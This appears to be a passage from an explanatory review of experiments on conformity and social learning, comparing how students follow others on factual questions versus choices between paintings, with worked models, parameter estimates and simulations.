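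The results from Konstanz provide some evidence that uncertainty doesn't explain everything. The statistical model accounts for how strongly students preferred each option, and the difference between facts and paintings remains even for students with no preference. Students also evidently had fairly stable hunches about the facts, even if these were often wrong. Predictions based on transitivity failed at most 34 per cent of the time in any treatment, whereas they would have failed half the time if students had been guessing at random.

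But having no preference can mean different things in the two tasks. Someone who likes two paintings equally may be sure of it, while someone who can't choose between two airports usually doesn't know the answer. Students used the slider to show how much they preferred one option to the other, so their responses don't distinguish being sure of a tie from being unsure which to choose.

In the 2020 version, Dvorak and colleagues measured difficulty in another way, by how evenly students divided between two options when they chose alone. Where students were more divided, they moved away from the majority slightly more often (a correlation of 0.11), but they did not move towards it more often (−0.06, which could be chance). If difficulty made people conform, we would expect the opposite. However, people who are all sure of themselves can still be divided, as they often are over paintings, and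 people can agree on an answer that none of them is sure about.

#### Stakes

Students conformed less on paintings, perhaps because giving in to the group could leave a student without a postcard she liked. On the factual questions, only the satisfaction of having been right was at stake.

The postcards are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Students with no preference between two paintings lost nothing by choosing the majority's, yet they also conformed less on paintings than on facts. Conformity was lowest in the experiment with designers, who had no colour to take home, but that experiment differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

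It is also unclear whether paying for correct answers would have widened or narrowed the gap between facts and paintings. Baron and colleagues found that a prize for accuracy made people conform more when a task was hard. If the same is true of the Konstanz questions, payment would have widened the gap.

#### Identity

People can learn something about your taste from a postcard on your wall, but little about you from your answer to a question about airport passengers. The experimenters also used a different set of paintings for each group's postcards, so a student who chose differently from the other two could go home with a card that nobody else in the session had. This gave anyone who wanted to be different a reason to avoid the majority's painting.

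If the wish to be different had been strong, some students should have anticonformed in the control, where there was no reward to compete for. The 2020 analysis found only one type of student there, a conformist type. It could have missed a few anticonformists among 60 students, and a mild wish to be different could have made everyone slightly less conformist without turning anyone against the majority. But clear anticonformists appeared only when students could win money, which suggests that most of them were trying to attract a reward rather than express themselves.

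#### A sharper test

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking two questions about the same pair of paintings. Some students would say which painting they liked better, and others which had sold for more at auction. Everyone would state how sure they were, and nobody would take anything home. If conformity depends on whether a question has a correct answer, students should follow the group more on price than on taste, even when they are equally sure. If it depends on uncertainty, equally confident students should follow the group about equally often on both questions, and showing the paintings only briefly should make students conform more, even about which one they like.

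## Separating own preference from social learning, 2020 to 2024

Suppose households in one town own four van Gogh prints on average, and households in another own one. People in the first town may like van Gogh more, they may live near a museum with a cheap gift shop, or they may buy prints because their neighbours have them. Any of these would produce the same difference between the towns.

The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

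### Why similar behaviour doesn't prove influence

Suppose that people buy some prints because of their own taste, and *b* more for each print that the average household owns. Then

average = own taste + *b* × average, so average = own taste / (1 − *b*)

If *b* is zero, people in a town with an average of four prints have a taste for four. If *b* is 0.5, a taste for two produces the same average, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Both explanations fit the averages, so collecting more averages won't show which is right.

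Data on individuals don't always help either. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1993, gives the example of a researcher who knows the ability, ethnicity and achievement of every student in a school, but not which other students each of them pays attention to. If she assumes they look to others of the same ethnicity and ability, the data will be consistent with students who only mirror their group. If she assumes they look to everyone of the same ethnicity, and that their own ability and ethnicity also matter, the same data will be consistent with no influence at all. Manski thought this was why economists who doubted social influence and sociologists who considered it fundamental could disagree for so long.

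An outside event can sometimes help separate social learning from people's own preferences. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) examines academics who left one social media platform for another. When Brazil banned the old platform, about 7 per cent of Brazilian academics moved within 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent across the whole network. The researchers could then compare academics who were alike before the ban, some with contacts it affected and some without. Similar tastes can't easily explain a difference in whether these academics moved, although people with Brazilian contacts may also follow Brazilian news more closely.

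The order in which people adopt something can also help separate their own preferences from social learning, but not in a group where everyone sees everyone else. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) explains that once the first person in such a group has adopted it, all the others are exposed to the same influence. In larger networks, the method works only if no unobserved cause affects people who are connected.

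Even an S-shaped curve, the usual sign of conformist social learning, can result from people's own preferences. Suppose that newcomers to a town of van Gogh lovers copy the first household they visit if it owns the van Gogh. If it owns the Renoir, they copy it only half the time and otherwise keep looking. When four households in five own the van Gogh, a newcomer's odds of choosing it are 8 to 1 (89 per cent), rather than the 4 to 1 expected from copying a household at random. In a town of Renoir lovers, with the preference and the proportions reversed, the chance of choosing the van Gogh is 11 per cent. A researcher who pools the two towns will conclude that *f* is 1.5, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, even though nobody tends to follow the majority.

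Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced S-shaped curves in simulations. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, showed that the S shape disappears if you separate the simulated populations by the option they prefer. In their *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, Acerbi and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that real experimenters also pool their groups. Experimenters can separate the groups only if they know what people prefer.

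### Five choices alone and one in company

Dvorak and Fischbacher therefore measured preferences separately and controlled what people saw of others' choices. In December 2020, 174 students took part online in groups of six. Each set of four paintings made six possible pairs. Each student first chose alone between the two paintings in five of these pairs, marking the strength of each preference on a slider. The student saw the sixth pair later, together with the choices that the other five group members had made alone. This sixth pair was different for each member of the group. The study used ten sets of paintings and ten sets of answers, and collected 3,475 choices made after seeing other people's choices.

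As in the laboratory experiment, the researchers used transitivity to predict each student's preference, but now they could average two predictions. If comparing the Renoir and the van Gogh with a Monet gives a predicted preference for the Renoir of 0.5, and comparing them with a Cézanne gives 0.3, the average is 0.4. The strongest preference the slider allows is 1.

The reward, punishment and control treatments followed the same procedure as in the laboratory, again with 10 euros at stake, except that evaluators saw six choices instead of three.

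The other five had chosen alone, so you couldn't have influenced them. But a painting that appealed to them will probably appeal to you as well, so the design doesn't completely remove the reflection problem. This wouldn't matter if the sliders measured your preference perfectly. If they didn't measure it at all, and each person preferred the more popular of two paintings with a probability of 0.6, you would choose the van Gogh 58 per cent of the time when all five others had chosen it, even without seeing their choices. If tastes were more alike and the probability was 0.8, you would choose it 80 per cent of the time. The sliders did measure a good deal of your preference, so the real error must be smaller, but it probably makes students look somewhat more conformist than they were. It can't explain differences between reward and punishment, since the paintings were equally appealing in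 both.

### Building the model

The model has four parameters, which are easiest to add one at a time.

**Preference.** Let *d* be the strength of your predicted preference, from 0 to 1. If only preference mattered, your odds of choosing the option you prefer would be

e^(λ*d*)

where e is about 2.72 and λ (lambda) measures how much preferences count. If λ is zero, you choose at random. If λ is 5 and *d* is 0.4, your odds are e², or 7.4 to 1.

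**Social learning.** Now let *s* be the share of people who you believe choose the option you prefer. The odds become

e^(λ*d*) × (*s* / (1 − *s*))^*f*

where *f* is the social learning parameter. With λ at zero, this is the basic formula from cultural evolution.

**Prior belief.** In the basic formula, *s* is the share you have just seen. That causes trouble when all five others choose the van Gogh, because the formula then gives a chance of 100 per cent for any *f* above zero, and a single student who takes the Renoir proves it wrong. Dvorak and Fischbacher assume that you start as if you had already seen φ (phi) people choose each option. If *n* of the five others choose the option you prefer,

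*s* = (φ + *n*) / (2φ + 5)

If φ = 2 and all five people disagree with you, you believe that 2/9 of people agree with you, not zero. Larger groups have more influence in this model because they outweigh the prior belief. Dvorak and Fischbacher suggest that most of Asch's students resisted because they found it hard to believe that people would normally name the wrong line.

**Bias.** People may also expect others to agree with them. In the full model, the 2φ imaginary people don't divide evenly between the options. The odds that one of them shares your preference are e^(δ*d*), where δ (delta) measures the bias. If *q* is the corresponding share, then

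*s* = (2φ*q* + *n*) / (2φ + 5)

Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with you the false-consensus effect. Dvorak and Fischbacher also mention a possible motive. If you like the Renoir but don't want to be in a minority, you can avoid the conflict by persuading yourself that it is popular.

But a positive δ can arise without self-deception, because your own taste is evidence about other people's. If each person prefers the popular painting with probability 0.83, for example, two strangers agree 72 per cent of the time. Whether students expected too much agreement depends on how alike their tastes were.

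### The estimates

The table shows the average estimates for the two tasks. The ranges in brackets contain the middle 90 per cent of the values that are plausible under the model. The values of *f* are for the control treatment.

| Parameter | Questions | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| λ, weight of preference | 2.89 (0.99 to 4.72) | 5.09 (3.25 to 6.75) |
| *f*, social learning | 2.61 (1.81 to 3.55) | 1.22 (0.57 to 2.13) |
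| φ, strength of prior belief | 3.29 (1.66 to 5.72) | 1.98 (0.48 to 5.93) |
| δ, expecting others to agree | 2.89 (1.47 to 4.36) | 2.36 (0.32 to 4.18) |

On questions, λ and δ are equal, so an average student expects others to choose each answer as often as she would if she followed only her own preference. With paintings, she seems to recognise that tastes differ. If her preference for the Renoir is 0.4, she would choose it 88 per cent of the time based on that preference alone, but she expects only 72 per cent of others to choose it. However, the ranges for λ and δ overlap, so this difference could be due to chance.

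To see how the parts work together, suppose that you have a preference of 0.4 and all five others have chosen the other option.

| Step | Question | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of keeping your choice, from preference alone | 3.2 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Share you expected to agree with you | 76% | 72% |
| Share you believe agree after seeing the five | 43% | 32% |
| Factor by which social learning multiplies your odds | 0.49 | 0.39 |
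| Final odds of keeping your choice | 1.6 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| Chance of keeping your choice | 61% | 75% |

You are more likely to stick to the painting because you give more weight to your own preference. This is true even though the group reduces your odds slightly more for the painting, since *f* is lower but your prior belief is also weaker.

If your preference is 0.1, you keep your answer to the question 17 per cent of the time and your choice of painting 30 per cent of the time. Increasing your preference to 0.4 makes you about 45 percentage points more likely to resist the group in both tasks. Dvorak and Fischbacher's claim that preferences guide choices of paintings, while social learning "determines" choices on questions, is therefore too strong. Your expectation that others will agree with you does account for more of the effect of preference on questions than on paintings.

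The averages also come close to some of the laboratory results, which the researchers didn't use to estimate them. The model predicts that a student with no preference who sees two others choose the same option will follow them 78 per cent of the time on questions and 70 per cent on paintings. The laboratory control group's figures were 82 and 70 per cent when both others had chosen against the prediction.

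### What reward and punishment changed

For paintings, the incentives worked as Dvorak and Fischbacher predicted. In the control treatment, the average student's response to the share of others who chose a painting was almost proportional, with a slight S-shape. The threat of punishment made the response clearly conformist, and the prospect of a reward made it nonconformist, though it still favoured the majority. A few students were anticonformists, with an estimated *f* below zero.

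For factual questions, neither incentive made a noticeable difference, and social learning was strongly conformist in all three treatments. This contradicted both the prediction and the laboratory results, in which Dvorak and colleagues had found that incentives moved students about as far on facts as on paintings.

The larger groups should have made a reward more effective, since standing out is more advantageous in a larger group when evaluators go by their own preferences, as they mostly did in both experiments. Group size could still explain the result if students thought evaluators were trying to reward the correct answer. If the evaluator agrees with a lone answer, opinions are tied two to two in a group of three, but are five to two against it in a group of six. Students who expected evaluators to count opinions had no reason to stand out on a factual question, but might still have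 done so with a painting.

Five people who agree are also much better evidence than two. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds that their shared answer is right are 7.6 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for two people. A student who wanted to know the right answer would find five people hard to ignore, even with 10 euros at stake. A larger group adds less in matters of taste.

The experiment may also have missed an effect of the incentives on questions. When *f* is high, even a large change in it has little effect on choices. A student with no preference who sees five others agree believes that about 72 per cent of people do. She follows them 86 per cent of the time if *f* is 2 and 94 per cent if *f* is 3. With about 58 students per treatment, the experiment could easily miss such a difference. Dvorak and Fischbacher show the treatment effects as curves and don't say how large an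 effect on questions they can rule out.

Students took part from home and could look up the answers, which might also have affected the results. But this can't easily explain why conformity on questions was so strong, because a student who had looked up the number of passengers in Madrid would have had no need to follow anyone. An experiment that varied only the size of the group would better show why the results differ.

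### Are people conformist about paintings?

Dvorak and Fischbacher describe conformist social learning as the norm in both tasks. This is well supported for questions, where the whole interval for *f* lies above 1. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020), which describes methods for tracing how behaviour spreads through networks, counts *f* as evidence of a conformist bias only if its entire 95 per cent interval is above 1. The estimate for paintings does not meet this standard even with a narrower 90 per cent interval (0.57 to 2.13).

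The estimate also depends on the assumption of biased beliefs. When the researchers fitted a version of the model in which students didn't expect others to agree with them, *f* for paintings fell from 1.22 to 0.58, which would make the average student a nonconformist learner. For questions, it fell from 2.61 to 2.08. Yet the two versions make nearly the same predictions about paintings. The table shows how often a student with no preference would choose the van Gogh.

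| Others who chose the van Gogh | With biased beliefs (*f* = 1.22) | Without (*f* = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 57% | 55% |
| 4 of 5 | 70% | 67% |
| 5 of 5 | 82% | 84% |

This can happen because the strength of the prior belief, φ, changes too, from 1.98 to 0.29. (According to the study's text, φ is larger in the simpler models, but its table shows that it is smaller.) A nonconformist learner, who trusts what she sees but responds weakly to it, will behave much like a conformist, who discounts what she sees but responds strongly to what remains, so their choices alone hardly distinguish them. The experimenters could have learned more by asking students how many of the others they expected to agree with them.

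For the same reason, a high *f* in this model doesn't mean that students copied the five people they saw more than proportionally. The average estimate of *f* for questions is 2.61. At the average estimates, if four of the five say Madrid, a student with no preference says Madrid 80 per cent of the time, which is the same share she saw.

#### Comparing the models

Dvorak and Fischbacher compared the versions using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new choices. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the model typically gives to the option a student chose. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent.

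| What the model includes | WAIC | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, social learning and biased beliefs | 3157 | 63.5% |
| Preference and social learning | 3180 | 63.3% |
| Preference only | 3652 | 59.1% |
| Social learning only | 4192 | 54.7% |

Students clearly used both their own preferences and other people's choices, and a model with only preferences does better than one with only social learning. Adding biased beliefs improves the score by 23 points, with no reported margin of error. The evidence that the average student was conformist about paintings therefore depends on a rather small improvement.

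#### How different are people from each other?

Individuals varied more in how they responded to paintings than to questions. In the control treatment, nearly everyone was conformist on questions, while a minority were nonconformist on paintings. This seems to support the idea that people vary more in how they learn from others in matters of taste.

But in the model, changing the task raises or lowers *f* by a similar amount for everyone, so the model can't show that *f* varies more in one task than in the other. Suppose that three students have an *f* of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 on questions. If *f* is 1.4 lower for paintings, they have 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The differences between them are the same, but one of them is now a nonconformist, and their choices will vary more. If they believe that 80 per cent of people prefer the van Gogh, and have no preference themselves, they choose it 70, 84 and 92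 per cent of the time. With the same belief about a question, they follow the majority between 94 and 99 per cent of the time. So people's choices may well vary more with paintings, but this could be just because they conform less on average.

The model also assumes that reward and punishment change every student's *f* by about the same amount. Suppose that two students have an *f* of 1.8 and 0.4 for paintings, and that a reward lowers the average by 0.7. The model would put them at about 1.1 and −0.3, making the second an anticonformist. But the reward might instead have lowered the first student's *f* to 0.4 and had no effect on the second, in which case neither would be an anticonformist. The model's few anticonformists under reward are therefore weaker evidence than the types of student in the laboratory experiment, which didn't depend on this assumption.

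### One hundred rounds

Dvorak and Fischbacher also used their estimates to simulate what would happen if students kept seeing one another's choices. They simulated 120 pairs of options for 100 rounds. In each round, every simulated student made a choice and then saw the choices of five others drawn at random from the same treatment.

On many questions, the simulated students eventually all gave the same answer, whatever the treatment. They rarely all agreed about paintings, and how divided they remained depended visibly on the treatment.

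Students became unanimous about questions, even though they follow a majority of four in five only 80 per cent of the time, because their prior beliefs matter less as they see more choices. They start with six or seven imaginary choices, and after 20 rounds they have seen 100 real ones. If 80 of the 100 were for Madrid, a student with no preference says Madrid about 97 per cent of the time, and the majority keeps growing.

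The simulated groups tended to converge on whichever answer students had favoured on average at the start, whether or not it was right. If most students had leaned towards Miami, the groups would probably have grown more and more confident in the wrong answer.

In both tasks, the option that became more common was usually the one students preferred on average. Dvorak and Fischbacher conclude that social norms are not arbitrary, and that you can often learn what people like from what they do, even if they have influenced each other.

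In models of pure conformity, such as the one in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, the option that is most common at the start takes over completely, regardless of its quality. Suppose instead that everyone slightly prefers the Renoir, with odds of 1.5 to 1, and knows how many others choose it. If *f* is 2, the Renoir takes over as long as more than 40 per cent of people choose it at the start, so it can win from a minority. If *f* is 0.5, neither painting takes over, and the Renoir ends up with 69 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if people ignored each other.

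One exception came from another set of simulations, in which one person in five strongly preferred one option and the rest weakly preferred the other. When people were conformist, the whole group could converge on the minority's preferred option.

The outcome also depends on people's first choices. In the simple case with *f* = 2, the Renoir will disappear if fewer than 40 per cent of people choose it at first, even though everyone likes it better. Groups in the simulations usually avoided this because students began with choices that reflected their own preferences. But many real customs began for reasons that no longer apply, so what most people do can be a poor guide to what they like. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, for example, groups kept up a behaviour that almost nobody still wanted.

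Dvorak and Fischbacher's simulations assume that preferences and ways of learning stay the same for all 100 rounds and in larger groups. They warn that they can't confirm this from their data. For example, someone who lives with a van Gogh for a year may come to like it or tire of it. The simulated students also never find out which answers are correct, whereas real people can eventually look up how many passengers used an airport.
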